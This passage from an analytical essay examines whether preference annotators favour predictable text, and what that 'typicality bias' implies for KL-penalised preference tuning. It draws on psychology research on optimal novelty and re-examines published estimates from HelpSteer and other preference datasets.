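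Another possible explanation is that people dislike uncertainty. Vogel and colleagues (2020) point out that prototypes are the easiest members of a category to identify. An annotator might then mark down a response because it isn't clearly a joke or a story, but still enjoy an original joke that is easy to recognize as one.

### Liking for the moderately new

The best-known theory of optimal novelty comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. As Giora, Fein and colleagues (2004) explain in *Weapons of Mass Distraction*, Berlyne built on a nineteenth-century curve by Wilhelm Wundt. In his theory, liking follows an upside-down U. It rises with a stimulus's power to arouse, which depends on qualities such as novelty and complexity, peaks when that power is moderately high, and then falls until the stimulus becomes unpleasant. Repetition moves a stimulus along the curve from the new end to the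 familiar end, which would explain why liking first grows with exposure and later declines.

Tests of the theory have had mixed results. *Difficulty and pleasure in the comprehension of verb-based metaphor sentences* (Errington, Thye and Mirman, 2022) cites studies of music that support it, but also studies that found a linear or even a U-shaped relationship. One reason may be that researchers define and measure complexity in different ways.

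Industrial designers have a similar rule, which Raymond Loewy called "most advanced, yet acceptable" in 1951. Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen (2003) tested it in three studies of consumer products. According to a summary by Wozniak (2012), participants in the first study rated pictures of sanders, telephones and teakettles for typicality, novelty and attractiveness. Neither typicality nor novelty alone correlated significantly with liking, but when the researchers held one constant, the other correlated strongly with liking (above 0.75).

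The effects of typicality and novelty on liking had masked each other because typical products are rarely new. For example, if typicality and novelty have a correlation of −0.9 and each has a correlation of only 0.17 with liking, holding either one constant raises the other's correlation with liking to about 0.75. Together they would explain about 58% of the variation in liking, close to the 56% that the two ratings explained in the study of 14 telephones.

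People might call a telephone a good example of a telephone because they like it, which would inflate the link between typicality and liking. Hekkert and colleagues therefore also measured typicality as each telephone's average similarity to the others, and the result barely changed.

Log-likelihood can't separate typicality from novelty, since it is low both for original jokes and for broken ones. If annotators like new ideas in a familiar form, log-likelihood alone could predict their choices poorly even though they care about both qualities.

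### Familiar phrases with a twist

The experiments by Giora and colleagues come closest to text generation. The researchers argue that people most enjoy an "optimal innovation", which brings a familiar meaning to mind while adding a clearly different one. Eighty students rated four versions of Hebrew phrases for familiarity and pleasure, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The English examples below are the researchers' own.

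| Version | Example | Familiarity | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar phrase | Body and soul | 6.79 | 3.79 |
| Slight variation | Bodies and souls | 5.52 | 3.42 |
| Twist | Body and sole | 4.04 | 5.31 |
| New phrase | Bobby and Saul | 2.02 | 2.56 |

Students enjoyed the twist most by a clear margin, but the ratings don't form a smooth upside-down U. The slight variation was less familiar than the original phrase, yet students enjoyed it a little less. Moderate unfamiliarity was evidently not enough, and the second meaning seems to have mattered. In a separate check, people judged the meaning to differ from the original's 95% of the time for the twists and 23% of the time for the slight variations.

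Visual jokes produced a similar but smaller difference. On average, students rated familiar drawings, such as a peace dove, 3.23 for pleasure. They rated drawings with a twist, such as a dove with a hand for a wing, 3.76, and unfamiliar drawings 2.68.

Another experiment shows that readers can enjoy a text more when it takes more effort. Thirty graduate students read an advertisement for a guide to Israel's political factions after one of three openings. The first was the idiom "You don't know your right from left?", which takes on a political meaning once the reader reaches the advertisement. The second introduced the guide plainly, and the third was unrelated to it.

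| Opening | Time to read the advertisement | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom with a new meaning | 2.89 seconds | 4.09 |
| Plain introduction | 2.51 seconds | 2.77 |
| Unrelated sentence | 3.11 seconds | 1.57 |

Readers enjoyed extra work when it led them to a second meaning. Ease of processing alone doesn't explain what they liked, because they didn't rate the plain introduction highest. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it either, because they read the unrelated introduction most slowly and rated it lowest.

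Other kinds of novelty give mixed results. Errington and colleagues had 60 people rate, on a seven-point scale, how much pleasure they got from familiar metaphors and altered versions. Changing the verb lowered ratings by 0.27 points for moderate changes, such as "I brush the meaning" in place of "I grasp the meaning", and by 0.75 for stranger ones, such as "I tickle the meaning". Extending the metaphor moderately, as in "I grasp the meaning and shake it vigorously", raised ratings by 0.40. Stranger extensions, such as "and swing on it", lowered them by 0.37, though that drop could be due to chance.

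The extended sentences were about twice as long as the originals, which may explain why readers rated the moderate extensions above the originals. Length can't explain why they also rated them above the stranger extensions, which were equally long. Ease still mattered, since readers tended to give higher ratings to the sentences they found easier.

The joke about mugged coffee is the same kind of twist as "body and sole". It is new to an annotator who has never heard it, but a base model may give it a high probability because it is common online. If the annotator picks the joke because it seems fresh, a test based on log-likelihood counts the choice as a preference for typical text.

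Average log-likelihood also gives little information about where in a text the surprising words are. Suppose a pun uses a word with probability 0.001 where the expected word has probability 0.5. The swap lowers the average log-likelihood per token by 0.21 in a 30-token joke, but by only 0.03 in a 200-token story. A story with one excellent twist can therefore score almost the same as a story with none.

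### What the research on schema congruity found

Zhang and colleagues also cite schema congruity theory to support their claim that people accept information with less critical thought when it fits their existing mental models. A schema is a set of expectations about a category, such as what a soft drink should be like. One of the two works they cite is Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1989), *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation*, which reports three experiments with new products.

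Its participants rated products that departed moderately from their expectations more favorably than products that matched them or departed from them extremely. Optimal novelty predicts this pattern, and the results don't support a preference for the typical.

The psychologist George Mandler had proposed that a moderate mismatch makes people think more, and that this extra thought leads to a more favorable evaluation. That fits the claim that people think less about things that match their expectations. But in these experiments, products that matched expectations got lower ratings than moderately mismatched ones, so less thought was not associated with higher ratings.

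Later research casts doubt on the inverted U but doesn't show that people prefer the typical. *The Moderating Role of Prior Knowledge in Schema-Based Product Evaluation* (Peracchio and Tybout, 1996) found that only people who knew little about a product category preferred products that moderately mismatched it. More knowledgeable people rated products by what they associated with particular features, regardless of how well the product fit its category. Most annotators know a lot about jokes and stories, so the preference for moderate mismatch may not apply to them.

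Gao, de Hooge and Fischer (2020), in *How Does Incongruity Perception Influence Product Evaluation?*, ran five preregistered studies with products made from natural and repurposed materials. Earlier researchers had compared three levels of mismatch, but this paper measured it on a continuous scale. It found no relationship between mismatch and liking, on average or within individuals. Unusual materials are a narrow kind of novelty, and participants sometimes thought the materials would make the product work less well, so the result may not carry over to stories. Still, none of these three works supports the idea that people like things more when they match expectations better.

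### Quick pleasure and slower interest

People may like typical things at first glance and moderately new things after some thought. Graf and Landwehr proposed this in 2015 in their pleasure-interest model, which divides liking into two stages. In the first stage, which is automatic, people feel pleasure if something is easy to take in and displeasure if it is hard. The second stage happens only if they are motivated to think further. They then feel interest if thinking resolves an initial difficulty, confusion if the difficulty remains, and boredom if there was nothing to work out.

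This fits the advertisement experiment well. The idiom was harder to connect to the advertisement than the plain introduction was, but readers could work out the connection. The unrelated opening was also hard to connect, and further thought couldn't help. The dot patterns contained nothing to work out, so only the first stage should have affected the ratings, and students preferred the typical patterns.

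In this model, an annotator who favors the easier of two stories when choosing quickly might favor the one with a twist after reading both carefully. Looking at how long annotators took wouldn't be a fair test, because people also spend longer on difficult pairs. A researcher would need to randomly assign annotators to read quickly or slowly.

### How an inverted U changes the tuned model

To compare what the two theories predict for training, let s be a response's surprise, the negative of its log-likelihood under the base model:

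s = −log π_ref(y | x)

In the equation from Zhang and colleagues, the typicality term is then −αs, a straight line. The simplest inverted U replaces it with a quadratic term:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) − (κ/2)(s − s*)²

Here s* is the level of surprise that annotators like best, and κ (kappa) sets how quickly their liking falls on either side of it. Putting this reward into the exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives

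π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−(κ/2β)(s − s*)²) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

The straight line gave a single sharpening exponent, γ = 1 + α/β. With the quadratic, the exponent depends on how surprising the response is:

γ(s) = 1 + (κ/β)(s − s*)

Training therefore sharpens the distribution among responses more surprising than s* and flattens it among responses slightly more predictable than s*. When s is more than β/κ below s*, the exponent is negative and training reverses the base model's order, making the most clichéd responses less likely than somewhat fresher ones.

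Among equally good responses, the most probable after tuning are those with surprise near s* − β/κ. These are a little more typical than the annotators' ideal because the KL penalty still pulls toward the starting model. The gap shrinks as β gets smaller.

Suppose the four coffee jokes are equally good, β is 0.1, κ is 1, and annotators like the cold brew joke's level of surprise best. About 56 annotators in 100 would then pick it over the mugging joke. With a straight line and an α of 0.35, 56 in 100 would instead pick the mugging joke.

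| Joke | Surprise | Base model | Tuned, straight line | Tuned, inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee gets mugged | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Latte in therapy | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Cold brew's gap year | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Error 404, coffee not found | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

A preference for moderate novelty can still reduce variety. Two answers from the base model match 30% of the time, compared with 41% under the inverted U and 62% under the straight line. The inverted U also causes some collapse, but onto a different joke. If κ is only 0.2, two answers from the tuned model match 29% of the time, about as often as two from the base model.

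With more than four jokes to choose from, a middle level of surprise can allow much more variety. A response with surprise s has a base probability of e^(−s), so at most e^s responses can share that level. That allows about 20 responses at a surprise of 3 and about 22,000 at a surprise of 10. A model drawn toward that middle level could still produce thousands of different jokes if their true utilities are close enough.

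For longer texts, readers more plausibly react to the average surprise per token. Suppose a base model's equally good stories follow a bell curve on this measure, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If s* and κ now refer to the average per token, the mean after tuning is

- straight line: μ − (α/β)σ²
- inverted U: (μ/σ² + κs*/β) / (1/σ² + κ/β)

The second formula is a weighted average of the base model's mean and the readers' ideal. Suppose μ is 1.2, σ is 0.2, β is 0.1 and readers most like a surprise of 1.5. If α is 0.57, one of the estimates from Zhang and colleagues, the straight line lowers the mean to 0.97. If κ is 1, the inverted U raises it to 1.29. Halving β changes these means to 0.74 and 1.33. As the KL penalty weakens, stories therefore become more and more predictable under the typicality hypothesis, but move closer to the readers' ideal under optimal novelty.

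A positive estimate of α is compatible with both theories. For two equally good responses with surprise s₁ and s₂, the quadratic gives a reward difference of

r₁ − r₂ = κ(s̄ − s*)(s₂ − s₁)

where s̄ is the average surprise of the pair. The straight line gives α(s₂ − s₁), so the quadratic acts like a typicality weight of κ(s̄ − s*) that varies from pair to pair. A researcher who fits a single α to such data gets roughly an average of these weights. If most pairs are more surprising than readers' ideal, the estimate is positive even though the same readers would reject a cliché in favor of something fresher.

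Researchers could test this by letting the typicality weight vary with s̄. The weight should be about the same for all pairs under the typicality hypothesis, but under optimal novelty it should shrink as pairs become more predictable and turn negative for the most predictable ones. Under both theories, people should dislike very strange text, so pairs of predictable, well-written responses would best distinguish the two. Tuned models write such responses easily, so preference datasets built from their outputs should contain many of these pairs.

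## Whether likelihood predicts human ratings when quality is equal

Psychology gives reasons to expect that annotators like typical text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do, and how strongly, using HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored individual model responses for correctness, overall helpfulness and other qualities. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. For each response, they computed the average log-likelihood per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that uses only the difference in average log-likelihood to predict which response got the higher helpfulness score. The coefficient on that difference is their estimate of the typicality weight, α.

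They also fitted the model to all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness scores, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

| Pairs | Base model | α | Standard error | Rise in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 0.07 | 17 points |
| Equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 19 points |
| All, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.05 | 28 points |
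| All, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 29 points |

The last column shows how a response's chance of winning changes when it goes from one standard deviation less likely than its rival to one standard deviation more likely. In the first row, the chance rises from about 41% to about 59%, so a lead of one standard deviation raises it about 9 percentage points above 50%.

The published odds ratios imply that a one-standard-deviation gap in log-likelihood between matched responses is about 0.6 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). With a gap of that size, the geometric average of one response's token probabilities is almost twice the other's. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the more likely response got the higher helpfulness score in about 57% of the matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't give this figure, but it follows from their estimates. The Decoder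 reported that raters almost always picked the more likely answer, which would be a much higher rate than 57%.

α is about eight standard errors above zero, so chance can't explain the result. But with thousands of pairs, even a modest effect is easy to detect, and the small standard error doesn't rule out confounding by something correlated with typicality.

### What equal correctness leaves out

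The regression predicts which response got the higher helpfulness score, so it presumably excludes pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Raters considered the two responses in each remaining pair equally correct but not equally helpful, and the difference could come from clarity or completeness as well as familiar wording.

α also includes the effect of any such quality that correlates with log-likelihood. Suppose each point of clarity adds 1 to a response's reward, and responses whose log-likelihood is 1 nat per token higher are on average 0.57 points clearer. The regression would then give an α of about 0.57 even if raters did not care about typicality. The published regressions control only for correctness, but HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, so adding those scores would be an easy partial check.

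The fit to all 28,283 pairs also leaves open whether likelihood predicts ratings when quality is equal. Zhang and colleagues report α only with the correctness term included, but α for the same pairs without that term would also be useful. If adding correctness cut α sharply, then quality explains much of the link between likelihood and helpfulness, and the aspects of quality that nobody scored may explain more of it. The reported odds ratios imply that the gaps in likelihood have a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats per token across all pairs, twice that of the matched pairs, as one would expect if faulty responses are often very improbable.

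Length can also produce a positive α. A base model usually predicts later tokens better than early ones because it has more context, so long responses tend to have higher average log-probabilities. Suppose the first 50 tokens of any response average −1.5 and the rest average −1.0. A response of 100 tokens then averages −1.25, and one of 300 tokens averages −1.08. That gap is more than a quarter of a standard deviation in the matched pairs, although neither response is more conventional.

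People often choose the longer response. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a different team (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Users also tended to prefer answers with bold text and lists. A list repeats the same structure from item to item, which probably makes it easier to predict.

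But people don't always prefer longer responses. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, had annotators compare responses from many models with those of one fixed model, and chose the responses so that half were longer than the fixed model's and half were shorter. Always picking the shorter response agreed with the annotators 53% of the time, compared with 43% for always picking the longer one. The preference for longer responses in Chatbot Arena may therefore partly reflect something else, such as stronger models writing more. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found only a modest preference for length in human choices, and length alone couldn't separate chosen responses from rejected ones. Length could therefore account for some of α, but probably not all of it.

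In the same study, chosen responses had a slightly more positive tone, with a little more joy and love and a little less anger. Zajonc showed that common words tend to have pleasant meanings, so a preference for positive answers could also raise α slightly.

Averaging over the whole response may also poorly measure what raters notice. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, warns that the opening of an answer can have an outsized influence on votes and that some users don't read both answers carefully. If a rater decides after two sentences, only the typicality of those sentences can affect the vote, and an average over 300 tokens measures that poorly. This kind of error usually makes an estimate too small.

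### How raters judge correctness

The matching depends on the correctness scores, and people are not very good at scoring correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by models, for ten kinds of error, while other crowdworkers scored the same texts for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

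They also included some outputs that answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly rated these as less relevant, but also as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms. A correctness score therefore seems to partly reflect the rater's general impression of the response, so matching on correctness could hide part of the bias in this way too.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models write assertively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language. The three researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive outputs. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

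Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The study didn't measure how likely the outputs were under a base model, so it can't show how much these preferences contribute to α. If assertive text is more predictable, for instance because it has fewer qualifications, α includes some of the raters' preference for assertiveness. The preference for complexity probably lowers α, since rare words reduce the log-likelihood. Raters may have good reason to prefer complex outputs, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in them.

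Leaving real differences in quality out of a Bradley-Terry regression shrinks the estimate of α, even if those differences have nothing to do with typicality. Suppose the true α is 0.57 and one response in every pair, chosen at random, is better by 1 unit of reward. A response whose log-likelihood is higher by 0.6 nats per token then wins about 57% of the time instead of 58%, and the regression returns an α of about 0.45. The estimate from HelpSteer could therefore be too high or too low, although the most obvious omitted qualities, clarity and completeness, would make it too high.

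### Rates on four other datasets

Most other preference datasets have no separate scores for correctness. For four of them, Zhang and colleagues instead counted how often the preferred response was also the more likely one according to a base model. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and repeated the count with five base models.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 4B |
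|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 54.2% | 56.4% | 52.4% | 54.3% | 51.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% | 59.8% | 57.8% | 58.4% | 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58.0% | 59.5% | 57.5% | 60.2% | 59.0% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 61.7% |

All 20 rates are above 50%. The paper's text describes them as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the two lowest are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above it. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about ±2 points, so the lowest rate is consistent with no preference and the second lowest is barely outside the margin. Both come from the summaries dataset, one of the two in which people made all the judgments.

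The rates for UltraFeedback measure GPT-4's preferences, which only partly match people's. In the comparison by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 favored responses with emojis and links, and people didn't. The table's evidence on human annotators therefore comes from the summaries and HelpSteer2, the successor to the dataset that α came from.

These counts do not hold quality constant. If annotators rejected broken responses and otherwise chose at random, the rate would be 58% when 16% of pairs contained a broken response, and 52% when 4% did. The summaries may have the lowest rates because they are short and all serve the same purpose, which limits how much they can differ in length, layout or quality. People may also judge summaries mostly by accuracy, which would make typicality matter less.

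Larger base models gave higher rates than smaller ones from the same family, apart from one tie. Zhang and colleagues present this as a stronger bias, and a larger model may measure typicality better. But it also more reliably gives a lower probability to text with a wrong fact or a contradiction, so its likelihoods may simply track quality more closely.

Mixing responses from different models adds a further problem, because a better model may write text that is both more useful and more predictable. UltraFeedback has responses from four models for each prompt. Howell, Christian and colleagues (2023), in *The economic trade-offs of large language models*, asked a retailer's customer-service agents whether they would send, edit or ignore replies written by three models. Across all the replies, agents were more willing to use those with lower perplexity, but the link was not statistically significant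 among the replies of any one model.

Even the pooled link was weak. The fitted line predicts that agents would use 59.5% of replies from a model with an average perplexity of 7.1 and 64.7% from one with an average of 1.9. Agents also disagreed a lot with each other, and said they would send a colleague's actual reply only 77% of the time. The test set had only 287 conversations, so an effect as small as the one in HelpSteer could have gone unnoticed within a single model's replies.

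No independent team seems to have repeated the matched comparison on other human ratings. Nik Khah and Bahreini came closest when they tried to build pairs of equally good stories, but they failed because too many of the less predictable stories were broken. The estimate of α for human annotators still comes from one dataset.

### How much an α of 0.57 changes a tuned model

Zhang and colleagues show that α is positive, but they don't calculate how much a bias of the size they estimate would change a tuned model. That calculation gives two answers that seem to conflict.

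The first uses the sharpening exponent γ, which is 1 + α/(βT) for responses of T tokens because α comes from per-token averages. The KL coefficient β varies widely in practice. In their own experiments, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues set it to 0.1 for DPO and started it at 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. With α at 0.57, the exponents are:

| Length of response | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
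|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 3.85 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.29 |

At a β of 0.1, the bias appears to have almost no effect on a response of a few paragraphs.

The second answer compares two equally useful responses whose average log-likelihoods are 0.4 nats per token apart, a gap somewhat smaller than one standard deviation in the matched pairs. The more typical one has a reward advantage of 0.57 × 0.4, or 0.228, and about 56 annotators in 100 would choose it. Tuning with a β of 0.1 multiplies its odds against the other response by

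e^(0.228 / 0.1) ≈ 9.8

The length T doesn't appear in this formula. The odds rise about tenfold whether the responses have 20 tokens or 200.

Both answers are right, and they differ because γ measures the change relative to the base model's odds, which grow exponentially with length. A gap of 0.4 nats per token adds up to 8 nats over 20 tokens, so the base model favors the more typical response by e^8, or about 3,000 to 1. Tuning adds 2.28 to the exponent, which makes the odds about 29,000 to 1. Over 200 tokens, the gap adds up to 80 nats, and tuning raises the odds from e^80 to e^82.28. Adding 2.28 increases 8 by 29% and 80 by 3%, which gives the exponents of 1.29 and 1.03 in the table.

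Which description is more useful depends on what a reader would notice. For a short joke that the base model produces repeatedly, γ is more useful. The mugging joke and the latte joke, at 30 tokens each, differ by only about 0.01 nats per token, so tuning hardly changed their probabilities in the earlier example.

For stories, the change in odds is a better guide to the effect of tuning than the exponent. A base model will almost never write the same 200-token story twice, so the useful odds are between kinds of story, which readers notice, rather than between two particular stories. Suppose the base model writes predictable stories half the time and fresher ones the other half, and the predictable ones have an average log-probability 0.4 nats per token higher. Any one predictable story is far more probable than any one fresh story, but there are far more fresh stories to write, so the two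 kinds come out equally often. Tuning with an exponent of only 1.03 multiplies the odds of the predictable kind by 9.8, and the model then writes predictable stories 91% of the time.

This result depends heavily on how much of α is bias. Even if all of it is, the standard error means the factor could be anywhere from about 5 to 17. If half of α reflects clarity and other real merits, the factor due to bias is about 3, and the share of predictable stories rises from 50% to 76%. If nine-tenths of α reflects such merits, the share rises only to 56%. But with a β of 0.01, the remaining tenth brings the share back to 91%.

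All of these figures describe the theoretical optimum, and real training can stop well short of it, as it evidently did with Olmo 3's RL-Zero models.

### Other studies of likelihood and quality

Several other studies seem to contradict a positive α, *HREF* most strongly. In that study, a method based on perplexity agreed with annotators 50.3% of the time, while picking at random agreed 48.2% of the time and one annotator agreed with the others 67% of the time.

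But this method doesn't measure how typical the responses are. Lyu and colleagues took an answer that a person had written to the same instruction and computed its perplexity under each of the two models. They picked the response from the model that gave the human answer the lower perplexity. The result shows that how well a model predicts a human answer is a poor guide to whether people will like the model's own response. Annotators could still favor responses that are likelier under a separate base model.

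Another apparent contradiction comes from Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. They sampled 2,000 texts at each of 25 settings from a version of Llama 2 7B tuned to be helpful. They scored each text with the reward model used to train that version, and computed the text's log-likelihood under the model from before that training. Individual texts with a higher log-likelihood tended to have a higher reward, with a rank correlation of 0.38. But when they built large collections of texts, the collections with a higher average log-likelihood tended to have a lower average reward, with a correlation of −0.93.

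The reversal follows from the solution for training with a KL penalty. Taking logarithms gives

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

In a large sample from the tuned model, the average of the left side is almost always close to a fixed value, just as a long run of biased coin tosses almost always has about the expected number of heads. The averages of log π_ref and r/β therefore add up to nearly the same total in almost every large sample, so if one is higher, the other has to be lower.

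A small example shows how both correlations can hold. Suppose β is 0.05 and there are two collections of two texts each. The texts in the first have log-likelihoods of −50 and −10 and rewards of 1 and 3. Those in the second have log-likelihoods of −54 and −14 and rewards of 1.2 and 3.2. Within each collection, the likelier text has the higher reward. But the second collection has the lower average log-likelihood (−34 against −30) and the higher average reward (2.2 against 2). Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

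The trade-off between averages holds for any reward function, including one with a positive α, so it is not evidence against typicality bias. Annotators compare individual responses, and at that level the correlation was positive. But this correlation only weakly supports a positive α, because it comes from a reward model rather than people and pools answers to 1,000 different prompts. A correlation pooled across prompts may mean little, since the link Zenn and Geiping found between probability and correctness mostly disappeared among answers to the same prompt.

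Meister and colleagues found that ratings peaked for stories of about average information content, which is harder to reconcile with a positive α. The pattern remained after they adjusted for length, so a preference for longer stories doesn't explain it.

The study's data cover mainly one side of the peak. Most of its text generation methods favor probable tokens, and less than 5% of the rated texts were clearly less probable than average. The study therefore compares ordinary text with text that is too predictable, and provides little evidence about text that is too surprising. If most HelpSteer pairs lie on the surprising side of the peak, both results could come from the same curve.

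That explanation has a weakness, because tuned assistants generally write more predictable text than people do. The responses in preference datasets should therefore mostly fall on the predictable side of the peak, where the curve implies a negative α. The stories came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, and weak models tend to repeat themselves, so the peak may instead partly reflect that repetition.

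The raters also scored different qualities: fluency and naturalness in the study of stories, and helpfulness across many kinds of request in HelpSteer. Predictable text suits instructions for a router better than it suits a story. The best level of predictability may well differ between the two, in which case α could be positive for instructions and close to zero, or negative, for fiction. Zhang and colleagues expect typicality to matter most in creative writing, but their estimates pool every kind of request in HelpSteer.

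## Why people reject ideas they would call creative

A positive α shows that raters favored predictable responses, but not why. The reasons may include quality, ease of reading and taste. Another may be that people who say they value originality choose the safer option when they feel unsure. The main evidence for this last reason comes from studies of how people judge inventions, research proposals and circus acts, so it applies to raters only by analogy.

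### Attitudes to creativity under uncertainty

In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) proposed that people have mixed feelings about creative ideas, because the newer an idea is, the harder it is to know whether it will work. They expected the negative feelings to surface when people want to reduce uncertainty.

In their first experiment, they told 28 of the 73 participants that a random lottery would decide whether they received extra money, and offered the other 45 none. A pilot study with 82 people had confirmed that the lottery made people feel more uncertain. The lottery had nothing to do with creativity, so any effect on attitudes had to come from the participants' state of mind.

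Everyone then took an implicit association test, which researchers use to infer attitudes from how fast people sort words with two keys. In one round, participants pressed one key for words about creativity ("novel", "inventive") or bad things ("vomit", "poison"), and the other for words about practicality ("useful", "functional") or good things ("sunshine", "cake"). In another round, creativity shared a key with the good things. Researchers take faster sorting when two ideas share a key as a sign that people associate those ideas more closely.

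The test score, D, is the difference between a person's average times in the two kinds of round, divided by the standard deviation of their times. A positive D means a bias against creativity relative to practicality. If a person's times have a standard deviation of 400 milliseconds, a D of 0.15 means they sort an average of 60 milliseconds faster when creativity shares a key with the bad things.

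In the second experiment, 140 students wrote a short essay. Half argued that every problem has only one correct solution, and half argued that every problem has more than one. After the same test, they rated the creativity of an idea for a running shoe on a seven-point scale. The shoe uses nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, which cools the foot and reduces blisters. Another 36 students had already rated the idea as creative (5.82) and practical (5.85).

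| Group | People | Average D | Creativity rating of the shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible lottery payment | 28 | +0.15 | not asked |
| No extra payment | 45 | −0.23 | not asked |
| Essay for one correct solution | 70 | +0.07 | 5.06 |
| Essay for more than one | 70 | −0.16 | 5.76 |

Both differences in D were statistically significant. The difference in the shoe's ratings was also statistically significant, at about 0.7 standard deviations. When Mueller and colleagues asked people directly how they felt about creativity and practicality, the groups gave similar answers, and nearly everyone was positive about creativity.

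Annotation resembles the second experiment in one respect, because asking annotators to pick the best response may encourage them to think there is only one, even when the request is for a joke. Mueller and colleagues suggest something similar about institutions that ask gatekeepers to pick the single best idea.

### How well the finding stands

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest study, *Why Reject Creative Ideas?* (Lee, Chang and Choi, 2017), used fear to create uncertainty. In it, 192 students in South Korea each watched a horror film scene, a news report about child abuse (to make them angry) or a cheerful wedding scene. They then took the implicit test and rated two inventions, a network of self-driving vehicles and a road that generates electricity from footsteps.

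The average D was 0.08 after the horror scene, −0.15 after the news report and −0.20 after the wedding. Frightened students also rated the inventions about half a standard deviation less creative than the others did. Anger is unpleasant too, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the result. But Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the frightened students felt more uncertain, and fear could have affected their ratings in some other way.

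The two papers show more clearly that people become less enthusiastic about creativity than that they dislike it. The three groups that were expected to be biased against creativity had average scores only about 1.5 standard errors above zero. Their pooled average is about 0.08, or 2.4 standard errors above zero, so a slight bias is plausible. The four comparison groups each leaned toward creativity by around three standard errors. The score also measures attitudes to creativity relative to practicality, so a positive D could mean that people like practicality more when they feel unsure, without liking creativity any less.

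The role of uncertainty is doubtful as well. In the second experiment, Mueller and colleagues asked students how uncertain they felt when evaluating an idea. Writing an essay arguing that problems have one correct solution raised this feeling by half a point on a seven-point scale. But the feeling had a correlation of −0.01 with the shoe's creativity rating and −0.13 with D, so students who felt more uncertain were no harsher. The essay may have made students think more narrowly, regardless of how uncertain they felt.

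The blog Replication Index argues that implicit test scores are much less valid than intelligence test scores. Random error in individual scores usually hides differences between randomly assigned groups, so it can't easily explain the differences found. Such error is a bigger problem for the claim that an unconscious bias lowered the shoe's ratings. Adjusting for the implicit test score (D) reduced the essay's effect on the ratings only from 0.64 to 0.56 points, so the measured bias accounted for about an eighth of the effect.

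A different implicit measure gives the opposite result. In four preregistered experiments, *The innovation bias* tracked people's hand movements as they chose between a current product and a newer one, such as a car and a self-driving car. The movements consistently leaned toward the newer product. The paper suggests that there is already some evidence that an innovation works, while a creative idea may be abstract and untested. If so, people object more to the lack of such evidence than to newness.

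Both Mueller and colleagues and Lee and colleagues asked participants only to rate how creative an idea was, not to accept or reject it. Someone can rate a shoe as less creative and still want to buy it, and an annotator can call a story original and still choose the other story in a pair.

### Novelty in research proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied evaluators making real funding decisions. They worked with a medical school that was awarding prizes for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system and had received 150 short proposals. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 experienced scientists, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

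To measure novelty separately from the scores, the researchers had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords. They then ranked the proposals by the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 of them are new, its share is one half.

After adjusting for the proposal's topic and format and the author's publication record, they found that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of all the scores. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novel ones tended to score higher, as optimal novelty predicts.

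Random assignment gave each proposal a fair mix of evaluators, which let the researchers show that scientists were harsher on proposals close to their own field. It doesn't isolate the causal effect of novelty, because nobody can randomly make a proposal novel while leaving the rest of it unchanged, and the novel proposals may have been worse.

The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that adding controls generally made the penalty larger, whereas it should have shrunk if hidden flaws in the novel proposals explained it. However, the adjusted estimate uses 689 scores, which cover only around 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. With so few proposals and a separate control for each topic keyword, a small change in the model could shift the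 estimate substantially.

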